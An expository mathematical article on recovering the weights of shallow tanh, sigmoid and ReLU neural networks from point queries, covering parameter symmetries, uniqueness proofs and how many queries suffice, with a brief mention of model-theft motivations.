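# Recovering the weights of a shallow neural network from point queries, and what this means for interpretability

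## Shallow networks, ridge functions and point queries

A shallow neural network is a function that applies one simple curve to many different weighted combinations of several input numbers and adds up the results. The coefficients in those combinations are the network's weights. Whoever trains the network knows the weights, but its users often do not, because many providers sell access through an interface that takes an input and returns only the output. The identification problem is whether one can work out the weights of a network f given only its output f(x) for any chosen input x.

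Mathematicians have studied versions of the problem since at least the early 1990s. Bona-Pellissier (2023), in the doctoral thesis *L'identifiabilité des réseaux de neurones profonds ReLU*, gives several practical reasons to study it. An attacker who has the weights can sometimes reconstruct training images, can more easily craft inputs that fool the network, and gets for free what the owner paid to train. Fornasier, Vybíral and Daubechies (2019), in *Robust and Resource Efficient Identification of Shallow Neural Networks by Fewest Samples*, connected the problem to interpretability, the effort to explain what a network computes and why, and called unique identifiability "clearly a form of interpretability".

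### Ridge functions and networks

The basic ingredient of a shallow network is the ridge function, which has the form g(a·x). The input x is a list of numbers, and a is a fixed list of the same length, called the direction. Their inner product, a·x, is the single number obtained by multiplying each input by the matching number in a and adding the results. The function g, called the profile, turns that number into the output. With two inputs, the graph of a ridge function can look like a sheet of corrugated iron, whose height rises and falls in one direction and stays level in the other. According to *Notes on ridge functions and neural networks* (2020), Logan and Shepp coined the name in their work on computerized tomography, which reconstructs an image from measurements along straight lines. Specialists in differential equations had long used the same functions, which they called plane waves.

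One ridge function is rarely enough, so one adds several with different directions: f(x) = g_1(a_1·x) + ... + g_m(a_m·x). Statisticians fit sums like this to data under the name of projection pursuit. A shallow network is the special case in which all the profiles are shifted and scaled copies of a single curve σ, the activation function. Xia and Xu (2025), in *Finite Samples for Shallow Neural Networks*, write it as

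f(x) = s_1 σ(a_1·x + b_1) + ... + s_m σ(a_m·x + b_m) + c.

Each term is a neuron with a direction a_i, a bias b_i that shifts the curve sideways, and an output weight s_i that stretches it. A network with d inputs and m neurons has P = m(d + 2) + 1 parameters, so one with 100 inputs and 50 neurons has 5,101. People loosely call all of these parameters "the weights".

Three activation functions come up often. The hyperbolic tangent, tanh(t) = (e^t − e^(−t))/(e^t + e^(−t)), is an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to 1. The logistic sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(−t)), has the same shape but rises from 0 to 1. Since tanh(t) = 2·sigmoid(2t) − 1, a result about one usually carries over to the other. The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, is max(0, t), which is zero for negative t and t otherwise. Tanh and the sigmoid are smooth everywhere, but ReLU has a kink at zero, which changes the theory considerably.

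### Querying the box

A point query is one evaluation of the unknown function at one input. Under active sampling, the investigator chooses the inputs and can, for example, query two points very close together to see how the output changes between them. Under passive sampling, the inputs come at random from a given distribution, as in an ordinary data set, and two of them will rarely be that close.

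Active sampling is a strong assumption, and theorems often require others as well. *Finite Sample Identification of Wide Shallow Neural Networks with Biases* (2022) assumes that the investigator can query the network at any point without noise, can evaluate the activation function, and knows the number of neurons. An attacker targeting a commercial model might have none of these advantages.

### What "unique" can mean

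No amount of querying will pin down the parameters completely, because different parameters can give exactly the same function. A symmetry is a change of the parameters that leaves the function as it was. Take this tanh network with two inputs, x = (x_1, x_2), and two neurons:

f(x) = 3 tanh(x_1 + 2x_2 + 1) − 2 tanh(x_1 − x_2 − 1) + 0.5.

Its directions are a_1 = (1, 2) and a_2 = (1, −1). Writing the second term first changes nothing, since the order of addition does not matter. Nor does it matter if one reverses every sign in a neuron. Because tanh(−t) = −tanh(t), the term −3 tanh(−x_1 − 2x_2 − 1) is the same function as 3 tanh(x_1 + 2x_2 + 1). Here are four of the possible settings, all with c = 0.5:

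| Setting | First neuron: s, a, b | Second neuron: s, a, b | f(0, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3, (1, 2), 1 | −2, (1, −1), −1 | 4.31 |
| Reordered | −2, (1, −1), −1 | 3, (1, 2), 1 | 4.31 |
| First neuron flipped | −3, (−1, −2), −1 | −2, (1, −1), −1 | 4.31 |
| Reordered, both flipped | 2, (−1, 1), 1 | −3, (−1, −2), −1 | 4.31 |

Two neurons can be listed in two orders, and each can take either of two signs, so eight settings of the weights give the same function. *Irreducible shallow tanh neural networks are a manifold* (Bioli, Gonnella and colleagues, 2026) gives the count for m neurons as 2^m·m!, which is about 3.7 billion for ten neurons.

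Reordering the neurons preserves the function for every activation function σ, but the other symmetries depend on σ. Bona-Pellissier gives a rule that covers most of them. Suppose σ(λt) = γσ(t) for fixed λ and γ and every t. Then multiplying a neuron's direction and bias by λ multiplies its output by γ, and dividing its output weight by γ cancels the change. For tanh, the rule gives the sign flip, with λ = γ = −1. For ReLU, the rule holds for any positive λ with γ = λ, so 3 ReLU(x_1 + 2x_2 + 1) is the same function as 1.5 ReLU(2x_1 + 4x_2 + 2). A ReLU network therefore has infinitely many equivalent settings, and it is common to require every direction to have length one. Some ambiguities remain even then, which Ramakrishnan (2026), in *A Complete Symmetry Classification of Shallow ReLU Networks*, traces to the identity ReLU(t) − ReLU(−t) = t.

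The sigmoid also has a sign flip, but it leaves a constant behind. Since sigmoid(t) + sigmoid(−t) = 1, the term 3 sigmoid(t) equals 3 − 3 sigmoid(−t), and the constant 3 is added to c. In a general sum of ridge functions, adding a constant to g_1 and subtracting it from g_2 leaves f unchanged. When the profiles are unknown, the length and sign of each direction a are arbitrary too, because the profile can absorb any rescaling of a. At most, one can recover the line along which a points and the profile up to an additive constant.

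If two tanh neurons share the same direction and bias, only the sum of their output weights affects f, so output weights of 3 and −2 give the same function as 1000 and −999. Theorems exclude such redundancy by assuming that the network is irreducible, meaning that no network with fewer neurons computes the same function. A tanh network is irreducible exactly when no direction or output weight is zero and no two neurons have the same direction and bias up to a sign. A network is identifiable if the available function values determine its parameters up to the symmetries.

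### Gradients, Hessians and rank-one matrices

For smooth activation functions, many recovery methods start by estimating the gradient of f at a point x, which is the list of its d slopes, one for each input. For a single ridge function the gradient is g′(a·x) times a, so wherever it is not zero it lies along the direction a. *Robust and Resource Efficient Identification of Two Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Fornasier, Klock and Rauchensteiner, 2019) describes how to approximate the gradient using only queries. For each input axis, the method subtracts f(x) from the value of f a small step ε along that axis, then divides by ε. This takes d + 1 queries in total. For the single neuron 3 tanh(x_1 + 2x_2 + 1) at the origin, the two slopes are about 1.26 and 2.52, a ratio of 1 to 2, so the direction is (1, 2).

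With two neurons this no longer works, because the gradient mixes both directions in unknown proportions. At the origin, the two-neuron network above has a gradient of roughly (0.42, 3.36), which points along (1, 8) and matches neither neuron's direction. Gradients at other points mix the directions differently, and enough of them determine the span of the directions, which is the set of all their linear combinations. For a network with five neurons and a thousand inputs, finding the span reduces the problem from a thousand dimensions to five. In the two-neuron example, the span is the whole plane, so finding it does not narrow the search.

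Second derivatives do better. The Hessian of f at x is a d-by-d matrix whose entry in row j and column k is the rate at which the slope along input j changes as input k moves. For a ridge function it equals g″(a·x) times the matrix a⊗a, whose entry in row j and column k is the jth entry of a times the kth. For example, if a = (1, 2), then a⊗a has rows (1, 2) and (2, 4). Every row is a multiple of a, and a nonzero matrix whose rows are all multiples of one vector has rank one. We can recover a from a⊗a only up to sign, because a and −a give the same products. This matters little, since tanh networks have the same sign ambiguity anyway.

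The Hessian of a whole network is also a mixture, of the matrices a_1⊗a_1, ..., a_m⊗a_m, with coefficients s_i σ″(a_i·x + b_i) that vary from point to point. A mixture of matrices is more useful than a mixture of vectors because the individual components can be identified by their rank. In the example, every Hessian has the form u(a_1⊗a_1) + v(a_2⊗a_2). A nonzero 2-by-2 matrix has rank one exactly when its determinant is zero, and the determinant of this mixture is 9uv, which is zero only if u or v is zero. The only rank-one matrices in the span are therefore the nonzero multiples of a_1⊗a_1 and a_2⊗a_2. One can estimate Hessians at two points where the proportions differ, find their rank-one combinations, and recover both directions from those.

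A single Hessian would not have been enough. At the origin it has the rows (−3.20, −2.56) and (−2.56, −8.96), and the standard decomposition of a symmetric matrix into rank-one pieces always returns perpendicular directions. Here it gives (1, 2.63) and (2.63, −1), but the true directions, (1, 2) and (1, −1), are not perpendicular.

Estimating the Hessian at one point takes (d + 1)(d + 2)/2 queries, which is 6 for two inputs and 5,151 for a hundred. Under passive sampling, the investigator cannot take small steps but can use averages instead. If the inputs follow a standard normal distribution, then by Stein's lemma the average of f(x)·x over many samples approaches the average gradient of f. A similar formula gives the average Hessian. The whole approach fails as it stands for ReLU, because the second derivative is zero wherever it exists. The investigator instead looks for the kinks, where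 neurons switch on. Each neuron's kink lies along a flat surface a·x + b = 0, and locating that surface gives a and b up to a common factor.

### Four questions

Fornasier, Vybíral and Daubechies ask which networks can be "uniquely determined in a stable way by finitely many training points". This combines three questions, namely whether the network is unique, whether recovery is stable, and whether finitely many points are enough. They also want an algorithm, which adds the question of how to compute the network from those points. The literature often conflates these four questions, although one can have a positive answer when another does not.

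For irreducible tanh networks, knowing f(x) exactly for every x determines the weights up to reordering and sign flips. Nobody ever has this much information, but if it were not enough to determine the weights, no set of queries would be.

In practice, an investigator can query a network at only finitely many points. *Stable Recovery of Entangled Weights* (2021) notes that a network has only P unknown numbers, so one would not expect to need infinitely many samples to find them. This count does not prove that finitely many samples are enough, because the equations are nonlinear and may have several solutions. Xia and Xu give a simple example of too few queries. If a network with one neuron, three inputs and no bias is queried at one point, every weight vector at right angles to that point gives the same value, σ(0). Finding a list of inputs that works for every network of a given size is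 much more demanding than finding one that works for a particular network. But a list tailored to one network is less useful to someone who can't see inside the network, because they don't know which network to tailor it to.

Function values also contain error, if only from rounding. Recovery is stable if small errors in these values cause only small, bounded errors in the result, so stability depends on whether the result means the weights or the function. For example, 1000 tanh(t + 0.000001) − 1000 tanh(t) is an irreducible network with output weights of 1000 and −1000, yet its value never exceeds 0.001. If the readings are off by that much, the network can't be distinguished from the zero function. Treating it as zero would predict the output well but get the weights completely wrong. Bioli and colleagues prove that weights cannot grow without bound in this way while the functions approach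 that of an irreducible tanh network with the same number of neurons. Their theorem gives no rate, so it does not establish how accurate the readings must be. Estimating a Hessian also amplifies errors, because it involves dividing by ε², the square of the step size. With a step of 0.01, errors of one millionth in the values can grow to 0.04 in a second derivative.

The last difficulty is computing time, since finitely many values may determine the weights without there being a practical way to compute them. Checking a proposed network against the values is easy, but finding it may mean searching a space with thousands of dimensions. Fornasier, Klock and Rauchensteiner recall that identifying even a very simple network is NP-hard in general, so a method that was fast in all cases would also give fast methods for a large class of problems that have no known ones. Fast methods may still exist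 for restricted families of networks, such as those whose directions are linearly independent or close to perpendicular, and the known algorithms depend on such restrictions.

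## Proofs of uniqueness when the whole function is known

Even if we know f(x) exactly for every input x, two different sets of weights might both produce f. If they do, subtracting one formula from the other gives a sum of ridge functions that equals zero everywhere. Whether the weights are unique therefore depends on how ridge functions can cancel, which in turn depends on what we know about their profiles. The argument is simplest when we know almost nothing about the profiles.

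### Sums with unknown profiles

Suppose g_1(a_1·x) + ... + g_r(a_r·x) = 0 for every x, and no two of the directions a_1, ..., a_r are parallel. The derivative of g(a·x) along a vector v is (a·v)g′(a·x), which is again a ridge function with direction a and is zero if v is perpendicular to a. Differentiating the sum along a vector perpendicular to a_1 therefore removes the first term and leaves the others as ridge functions with the same directions.

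With three terms, pick v at right angles to a_1 but not to a_3, and w at right angles to a_2 but not to a_3. Such vectors exist because a_3 is not parallel to a_1 or a_2. Differentiating along v and then along w leaves

(a_3·v)(a_3·w) g_3″(a_3·x) = 0.

The two inner products are not zero, so g_3″ is zero everywhere and g_3 is a straight line. With r terms, taking r − 1 derivatives removes every profile except a chosen one, whose (r − 1)th derivative must be zero. So every profile is a polynomial of degree at most r − 2.

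This argument needs profiles with enough derivatives. Buhmann and Pinkus (1999), in *Identifying Linear Combinations of Ridge Functions*, extended it to profiles that need only be integrable over bounded intervals. Some condition of this kind is necessary because there are wildly discontinuous functions h with h(s + t) = h(s) + h(t) for all s and t. For these, h(x_1) + h(x_2) − h(x_1 + x_2) = 0 even though h is not a polynomial. Pinkus (2012), in *Smoothness and uniqueness in ridge function representation*, showed that weak conditions exclude such functions, such as each profile being continuous at a single point. Tanh, the sigmoid and ReLU are continuous everywhere, so they satisfy this condition.

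If two sums of m ridge functions both equal f, and neither repeats a direction, their difference is zero and has at most 2m directions. If a_1 appears in the first sum and nothing parallel to it appears in the second, no other term in the difference shares its direction, so g_1 must be a polynomial of degree at most 2m − 2. Therefore, if no profile in the first sum is such a polynomial, the second sum must have the same m directions, up to length and sign. The difference then has only m terms, and corresponding profiles can differ only by polynomials of degree at most m − 2. With five terms, f determines the directions if no profile is a polynomial of degree 8 or less, and it then determines each profile up to a polynomial of degree at most 3.

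The exception for polynomials is real. The function x_1² + x_2² is a sum of two ridge functions along the coordinate axes, but it is also the squared distance from the origin, which does not depend on the choice of axes. For any angle θ,

x_1² + x_2² = (x_1 cos θ + x_2 sin θ)² + (−x_1 sin θ + x_2 cos θ)².

Every rotated pair of axes fits this function equally well, so no amount of data can distinguish between them. The Hessian is the same at every point, so a second point gives the same mixture as the first. Here m = 2, and the degree is exactly 2m − 2. The function x_1³ + x_2³, which is one degree higher, can be written as a sum of two ridge functions in only one way, apart from moving a constant between the profiles.

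Pinkus showed that the bound r − 2 is the best possible in general, but the examples that reach it have all their directions in one plane. If any d of the directions are linearly independent, the degree is at most (r − 2)/(d − 1), rounded down. For two ten-term sums with 100 inputs, this is 18/99, which rounds down to zero, so only constants could cancel. But the condition applies to the directions of both sums together, and those of the second sum are unknown. The condition can fail even with 100 inputs. For example, x_1² + ... + x_10² stays the same when its ten axes are rotated within their span, and the old and new axes all lie in that ten-dimensional space. When the sums can differ only by constants, Fornasier and colleagues fix these by subtracting f(0) from f and requiring every profile to be zero at zero.

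Buhmann and Pinkus also give a recipe for finding the directions. Choose two vectors v and w, and differentiate f at the origin 2m − 1 times, k times along w and the rest along v. The result is

C_1 q_1^k + ... + C_m q_m^k, where q_i = (a_i·w)/(a_i·v),

and C_i does not depend on k. Letting k run from 0 to 2m − 1 gives 2m numbers, from which one can solve for the m ratios q_i and the m coefficients C_i. Repeating this with d independent choices of w gives every component of every direction. The recipe requires that the (2m − 1)th derivative of each profile is not zero at the origin, or at some other convenient point. A polynomial of degree 2m − 2 or less fails this everywhere, so the recipe breaks down for the same profiles as the uniqueness theorem. Buhmann and Pinkus describe the method as "rather more theoretical than practical". With ten terms it needs 19th derivatives, and estimating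 those from function values means dividing by the 19th power of a small step.

### Tanh networks

In a network, the activation function is usually known, which should make recovery easier. Buhmann and Pinkus point out, however, that it no longer makes sense to assume that no two directions are parallel, because neurons can share a direction and differ in their biases. For example, a network may well contain the bump tanh(t + 1) − tanh(t − 1). We can still apply the theorem to find the directions if we treat all the neurons with a common direction as a single ridge function. We then have to separate the neurons inside each profile.

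As Xia and Xu recount, Sussmann proved in 1992 that a tanh network is irreducible unless it has a neuron with zero output weight, a constant neuron, or two neurons that agree up to sign. The harder part is proving that without one of these redundancies, no smaller tanh network computes the same function. Sussmann also proved the uniqueness result from the previous section, that an irreducible tanh network's function determines its weights up to reordering and sign flips.

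Complex numbers help show why. The function tanh(z) has poles, points where it becomes infinite, at z = iπ/2 and at every whole multiple of iπ away from it. On a line x = tv, each neuron becomes s tanh(αt + b) with α = a·v, and we can flip signs where necessary to make every α positive. If t is allowed to be complex, the poles of one neuron form a vertical column above and below the point −b/α on the real axis. They are π/α apart, and the first one above the axis is at height π/(2α). The spacing gives α, the position of the column then gives b, and the strength of each pole, s/α, gives s.

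Suppose that two irreducible tanh networks agree everywhere. Subtract one from the other and merge any neurons that coincide. If any neurons are left, take one with the largest α and look at its first pole above the axis. Neurons with a smaller α have their first poles higher up. Neurons with the same α have different biases, so their columns are elsewhere. Nothing can cancel this pole, but the difference of the two networks is zero and has no poles. So no neurons can be left, and the networks match. (A few unlucky choices of v make two different neurons coincide on the line, but almost any other choice avoids this.)

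For the two-neuron network from the previous section, setting x = (0, t) gives 3 tanh(2t + 1) + 2 tanh(t + 1) + 0.5. The first neuron has a column of poles above −0.5 that starts at height 0.79, and the second has a separate column above −1 that starts at height 1.57.

A network can be queried only at real inputs. In principle, its values there determine its values at complex inputs, because tanh networks are analytic, meaning that a power series represents the function near each point. The values of an analytic function on any small ball determine its values everywhere. But extrapolating from real to complex inputs magnifies tiny errors enormously, so the proof is no basis for a practical method.

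In *Rational Parametrizations of Neural Networks*, Helmke and Williamson (1992) proved a uniqueness theorem for almost any analytic activation function, not only tanh. They did this by matching networks with one hidden layer to rational functions (ratios of polynomials).

The poles become more informative in deep networks. Near its poles, a first-layer neuron outputs enormous complex values, and a second-layer neuron that receives them reaches its own poles repeatedly. The poles of the second layer therefore accumulate around those of the first, which reveals the order of the layers. Fefferman used poles in *Reconstructing a neural net from its output* (1994) to prove that the function of a generic deep tanh network determines the number of layers, their sizes and all the weights, up to the usual symmetries. *Recovering a Feed-Forward Net from Its Output* gives the exact hypotheses. Within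 each layer, no bias may be zero and no two may have the same absolute value. No weight may be zero, and the ratio of two weights leaving the same neuron may not be a fraction with a small denominator. A condition on ratios is natural here because every pole of tanh(t) is also a pole of tanh(3t). Random weights satisfy these hypotheses with probability one, but a network with pruned connections does not, because pruning sets weights to zero.

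Vlačić and Bölcskei (2019), in *Neural Network Identifiability for a Family of Sigmoidal Nonlinearities*, studied the same question for other S-shaped activations. Xia and Xu write that Vlačić and Bölcskei later extended the theory to any network whose connections form no loops. In the later theory, ambiguities in the weights come from identities in which a weighted sum of stretched and shifted copies of the activation σ is constant. For tanh, the basic identity is tanh(t) + tanh(−t) = 0, which produces the sign flip. Grillo and Montúfar (2026), in *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters*, describe the resulting list of ambiguities as complete except where nontrivial networks compute the zero function.

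### ReLU networks

A ReLU network has no poles, but its kinks do a similar job, since the flat surface on which a neuron's kink lies normally gives (a, b) up to a common factor. A positive factor is the harmless rescaling from the previous section. A negative factor is more troublesome, since it reverses the side of the surface on which the neuron is active, and the kink looks the same either way. Writing σ for ReLU, the identity

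σ(t) = t + σ(−t)

shows exactly what a reversal changes. Replacing sσ(a·x + b) by sσ(−a·x − b) removes the linear function s(a·x + b) from f and changes nothing else.

Reversing one neuron is therefore visible, but reversing several at once need not be. Take

σ(x_1 + 1) + σ(x_2) + σ(−x_1 − x_2).

The three expressions in brackets add up to 1, so this function equals

σ(−x_1 − 1) + σ(−x_2) + σ(x_1 + x_2) + 1.

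Both versions equal 6 at (2, 3), for example. No reordering or positive rescaling turns one into the other, because every direction has reversed. Xia and Xu restate a general theorem from earlier work about irreducible networks in which each neuron has its own surface. In such networks, besides reordering and positive rescaling, the only way to change the parameters without changing the function is to reverse a set of neurons whose vectors s_k a_k sum to zero and adjust c to match.

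For weights drawn at random, an exact cancellation of this kind has probability zero, so almost every shallow ReLU network is identifiable. But if the vectors s_k a_k for some set of neurons nearly cancel, reversing the set changes f only by a gently sloping linear function, which small errors can hide. Fifty neurons have about 10^15 subsets, so with only two or three inputs, the vectors for some subset will usually nearly cancel.

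The same identity can make neurons redundant in ways that have no counterpart for tanh. Xia and Xu give the example

σ(a_1·x) − σ(−a_1·x) + σ(a_2·x) − σ(−a_2·x).

Since σ(t) − σ(−t) = t, the first two terms add up to a_1·x and the last two to a_2·x. The whole function is (a_1 + a_2)·x, and two neurons are enough to compute it:

σ((a_1 + a_2)·x) − σ(−(a_1 + a_2)·x).

With a_1 = (1, 2) and a_2 = (1, −1), the function is 2x_1 + x_2. It has no kinks, and any other pair of directions with the same sum gives the same function. Even the two-neuron version, which is irreducible, is not identifiable, because σ(a·x + b) − σ(−a·x − b) − b equals a·x for every bias b. Irreducible ReLU networks, unlike irreducible tanh networks, are therefore not always identifiable.

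Xia and Xu also give a criterion for deciding when a shallow ReLU network is irreducible. First remove the obvious redundancy: drop neurons that contribute only a constant, and merge neurons whose (a, b) are positive multiples of each other. Two neurons can then share a surface only if they face opposite ways, and everything depends on how many such opposite pairs there are. One can rewrite a pair as a single neuron plus a linear function:

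sσ(t) + s′σ(−t) = (s + s′)σ(−t) + st = (s + s′)σ(t) − s′t.

This saves a neuron but leaves a linear function with slope sa or −s′a, depending on the form chosen. Reversing an unpaired neuron k adds s_k a_k to this slope. It remains to check whether some combination of these choices leaves a slope that few enough neurons can produce.

| Opposite pairs | Can the network lose a neuron? |
|---|---|
| None | No |
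| One | Only if some combination of choices makes the leftover slope zero |
| Two | Only if some combination makes it zero or parallel to one of the existing directions |
| Three or more | Always |

Two neurons can produce any linear function, so three or more pairs always save more neurons than the leftover needs. With two pairs, there is a net saving only if the leftover needs at most one neuron. One is enough if the leftover's slope is parallel to an existing direction, because the new neuron can then share a surface with an old one. With one pair, there is a net saving only if the leftover needs no neurons.

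However, the criterion needs a correction because it relies on every pair leaving a kink, and a pair with s + s′ = 0 leaves none. In the four-neuron example, both pairs cancel in this way. If a_1 and a_2 are not parallel, the leftover slope a_1 + a_2 is not parallel to either of them, so the criterion as stated would class the network as irreducible, even though two neurons can replace its four. The criterion is correct for networks in which no opposite pair cancels. These include almost all networks, since random weights do not produce opposite pairs.

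### Deep ReLU networks

In a deep ReLU network, a second-layer neuron receives a piecewise linear function of the input, so its kink is a surface that bends where it crosses the kinks of the first layer. At a typical crossing between kinks from different layers, the one that bends belongs to the later layer. With enough visible crossings, one can work out which layer each neuron belongs to and reconstruct the weights.

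Earlier results covered only networks of certain shapes. According to Grillo and Montúfar, Phuong and Lampert treated networks whose layers never get wider, and Grigsby and colleagues treated those whose hidden layers are at least as wide as the input. Grillo and Montúfar's own theorem, from May 2026, covers every architecture with at least two inputs and at least two neurons in each hidden layer. Each such architecture has a nonempty open set of identifiable parameters, meaning parameters that the function determines up to reordering neurons and positive rescaling. Because the set is open, any sufficiently small change to a setting in it stays inside it. The set therefore has positive volume, and random weights have some chance of landing there.

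Their proof builds such a network one layer at a time. They place each new layer's kinks so that they cross all the kinks of the previous layer, and keep at least one neuron in every layer active throughout the region of interest. Otherwise all of a layer's neurons could be inactive in part of the region, and the kinks of earlier layers would not show up there. They then show that any generic weight setting with the same function must have the same crossings, and hence the same weights. The last step excludes settings with special weights, such as those that cancel exactly. These settings form a set of lower dimension, so the functions they compute cannot cover the whole open set.

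The set of functions an architecture can compute therefore has dimension equal to the number of parameters minus the number of hidden neurons, because each hidden neuron's weights can be rescaled by one free factor without changing the function. For a shallow network with P = m(d + 2) + 1 parameters, the dimension is m(d + 1) + 1.

The word "most" in their title refers to architectures, not to settings of the weights. Grillo and Montúfar prove that many architectures also have an open set of settings that are not identifiable, even though no narrower network of the same depth computes the same function. This requires at least two hidden layers, at least four neurons in the last of them, and at least two inputs, two outputs and two neurons in every other hidden layer. Their construction gives two neurons in the last hidden layer positive weights and biases. The outputs of the previous ReLU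 layer are never negative, so these two neurons never switch off and leave no kinks. Their input weights form a matrix W and their output weights a matrix V, and the function depends only on the product VW. Replacing W by MW and V by VM⁻¹ leaves the product unchanged for any invertible 2-by-2 matrix M close enough to the identity. M has four free entries, and ordinary rescaling accounts for two of them, which leaves a two-dimensional family of different weights for the same function.

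Something similar can happen in a shallow ReLU network if the allowed inputs are limited, say to pixel values between 0 and 1. A neuron that is active on all of them adds only a linear function, with no kink. A tanh neuron cannot go undetected in this way, because the values of a tanh network on any small ball determine the whole function.

Grillo and Montúfar do not know how large the identifiable set is, so their theorem gives no estimate of the chance that a particular trained network belongs to it. They leave open the case of layers with a single neuron, and conjecture that some architectures with such layers have no identifiable parameters. They do not fully describe the sets of weights that produce the same function. They also list as an open question what happens when the function's values are known at only finitely many inputs.

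## Proofs that finitely many queries determine the network

The uniqueness theorems assume that one knows f at every input. With only finitely many queries, two networks that compute different functions might agree at every point queried. Whether some list of points rules this out depends on whether the list must work for every network of a given size or only for one. If two networks of that size agree at every point on a universal list, they compute the same function. A tailored list is chosen for a single network f and distinguishes it from every network of the same size that computes a different function.

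One can choose a universal list of inputs before seeing any outputs and reuse it for other networks. In *Finite Probes Suffice*, Sarangi, Sverdlov and colleagues (2026) use such lists to predict properties of a network, such as its accuracy on test data. They feed the network's outputs at a fixed list of inputs to a second network, which makes the prediction.

### ReLU networks have no universal list

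A finite list of queries cannot determine a network whose kinks can lie anywhere. Suppose every point on the list has x_1 < 100. Then σ(x_1 − 100) and σ(x_1 − 200), where σ is ReLU, are both zero at every point on the list, yet they are different functions. Choosing each query based on earlier answers does not help, because an investigator who gets zero every time must eventually stop, and both kinks may lie beyond all the points queried.

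One might hope to avoid this by considering only networks whose kinks pass through the middle of the sampled region. A construction by Xia and Xu shows that this would not be enough. It defeats any finite list when there are at least two inputs and two neurons. Choose a flat surface w·x + b = 0 that misses every point on the list, and a unit vector n at right angles to w. Then tilt two copies of the surface slightly in opposite directions:

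f(x) = σ((w + hn)·x + b) + σ((w − hn)·x + b).

The two kinks cross at a narrow angle. If h is small enough, no point on the list lies between them, so at each point the neurons are either both on or both off. When both are on, the terms hn·x and −hn·x cancel, and the sum is 2(w·x + b). When both are off, the sum is zero. Neither sum depends on h, so another small value of h gives a different network with the same outputs on the list. The outputs of the two networks differ only at points between the kinks, where one neuron is on and the other is off.

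For example, take σ(x_1 + hx_2) + σ(x_1 − hx_2), and suppose that every point on the list has |x_1| ≥ 1 and |x_2| ≤ 10. The networks with h = 0.02 and h = 0.05 agree on the whole list, but at (0, 5) their outputs are 0.1 and 0.25. Multiplying all the output weights by 1,000 changes these to 100 and 250, and the networks still agree on the list. Each network is irreducible because its two neurons have their kinks on different surfaces. Adding the same m − 2 neurons to each network extends the example to any larger m.

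With only one input there is no room to tilt anything, but Sarangi and colleagues get the same result with three neurons. The function

σ(x − p + h) − 2σ(x − p) + σ(x − p − h)

is a triangular hat of height h that is zero outside the interval from p − h to p + h. Two hats of different heights fit between the same neighbouring points on the list, and both are zero at every point on it.

### A list for one ReLU network

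A finite list of queries can still single out one given ReLU network. Xia and Xu prove this for networks whose m kinks lie on distinct surfaces, using md lines with 2m + 2 points on each, or (2m + 2)md points in total. A typical line crosses all m surfaces, which divide it into m + 1 intervals. f is linear on each interval, and the list includes two points from each.

Now suppose that another network with m neurons agrees with f on the list. Wherever three consecutive points on the graph are not in a straight line, this network must have a kink somewhere between the first and the third. It has at most m kinks on the line, so it can satisfy all these conditions only if it has one kink between each pair of points and the next pair. Its straight pieces are then the same as those of f, so its kinks are at the same places.

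This gives m crossing points on each line. The next step is to work out which crossings belong to the same surface. If a flat surface contains md crossings, at least d of them lie on a single true kink surface, because there are only m true ones. In general position, d points determine a flat surface, so the two surfaces are the same. Each kink surface determines its (a, b) up to a factor. The slopes along the lines then determine everything else up to the symmetries, including the reversals that leave a ReLU network's function unchanged.

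With 10 inputs and 5 neurons, there are 50 lines with 12 points each, or 600 points. Xia and Xu do not think this is the smallest possible number. Putting two points in every interval requires knowing where the kinks are, so the list of points can confirm a correct guess about the network but does not help to find one.

An investigator who does not know the kinks can settle for getting the function right at most inputs. Sarangi and colleagues prove a guarantee of this kind for passive sampling, assuming that the weights come from a closed, bounded set. For a shallow network with one output, they draw

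(6/q)(2P ln(96e(m + 1)/q) + ln(2/p))

random inputs, or more. Then, with probability at least 1 − p, every network that matches f on all of them also matches f everywhere except on a fraction q of inputs. With 10 inputs and 5 neurons, P is 61, and about 71,000 queries are enough for q = 0.1 and p = 0.01.

A rival network that differs from f on more than a tenth of inputs has a less than 0.9^N chance of matching f on all N random queries. There are infinitely many rivals, but on any finite list of inputs they have only finitely many patterns of agreement with f, and the proof bounds that number. It does not rule out rivals that differ from f only by narrow hats and wedges covering at most a tenth of inputs.

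### An explicit universal list for tanh and the sigmoid

Tanh networks are analytic, so two of them cannot differ only within a gap between the points in this way. They can still agree at isolated points, so a universal list must contain more points than two different networks could agree on. Xia and Xu construct such a list by counting how many times two networks can agree along a line.

On the line x = tv, the difference between two sigmoid networks is a constant plus a weighted sum of 2m terms of the form 1/(1 + e^(−αt−b)). Multiplying by all 2m denominators turns this into a sum of at most 2^(2m) exponentials with different rates. A sum of k such exponentials has at most k − 1 zeros, unless it is zero everywhere, so networks that agree at 2^(2m) points on the line agree along all of it. The same is true for tanh, which is a rescaled sigmoid.

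One line is not enough to recover the weights. Two neurons with different directions a_1 and a_2 can look the same along the line, which happens when v is perpendicular to a_1 − a_2. Xia and Xu therefore use many lines through the origin, with directions chosen so that any d of them span the whole space. At most d − 1 of these can be perpendicular to any given difference. The proof has to tell apart at most 4m vectors at a time, made up of the networks' directions, their reversals and zero. These form C(4m, 2) pairs, each of which can spoil at most d − 1 lines. One extra line guarantees that at least one is good, so the full list has

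(C(4m, 2)(d − 1) + 1) · 2^(2m)

points. With 10 inputs and 5 neurons, this means 1,711 lines with 1,024 points on each, for a total of 1,752,064. With 100 inputs and 50 neurons, it is about 2.5 × 10^36. Xia and Xu describe this as the first exact identification of such networks from a fixed finite list, and suggest shortening the list as future work.

### A random list of 2P + 1 points

*Full Rank and Stable Sampling of Tanh Networks* (Grohs and Trödler, November 2026) shows that a much shorter list is enough, because almost every list of 2P + 1 points is universal for tanh networks. For 10 inputs and 5 neurons, that is 123 points. "Almost every" means that points drawn at random from any open region of inputs, however small, work with probability one. The theorem gives no way to check whether a particular list works, whereas Xia and Xu construct theirs explicitly.

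Sarangi and colleagues had obtained the same number in September for any family of functions that is analytic in both its inputs and its parameters. Transformers with smooth activations are one such family. They showed that the queried values determine the function, and Grohs and Trödler add that for tanh these values also determine the weights.

Both papers rely on the finite witness theorem, which Amir, Gortler and colleagues (2023) proved in *Neural Injective Functions for Multisets, Measures and Graphs*. Roughly, if infinitely many analytic equations together define a set, then finitely many randomly chosen ones define the same set. They were originally working on nearly the reverse problem, identifying an unknown collection of points from the summed outputs of randomly chosen neurons.

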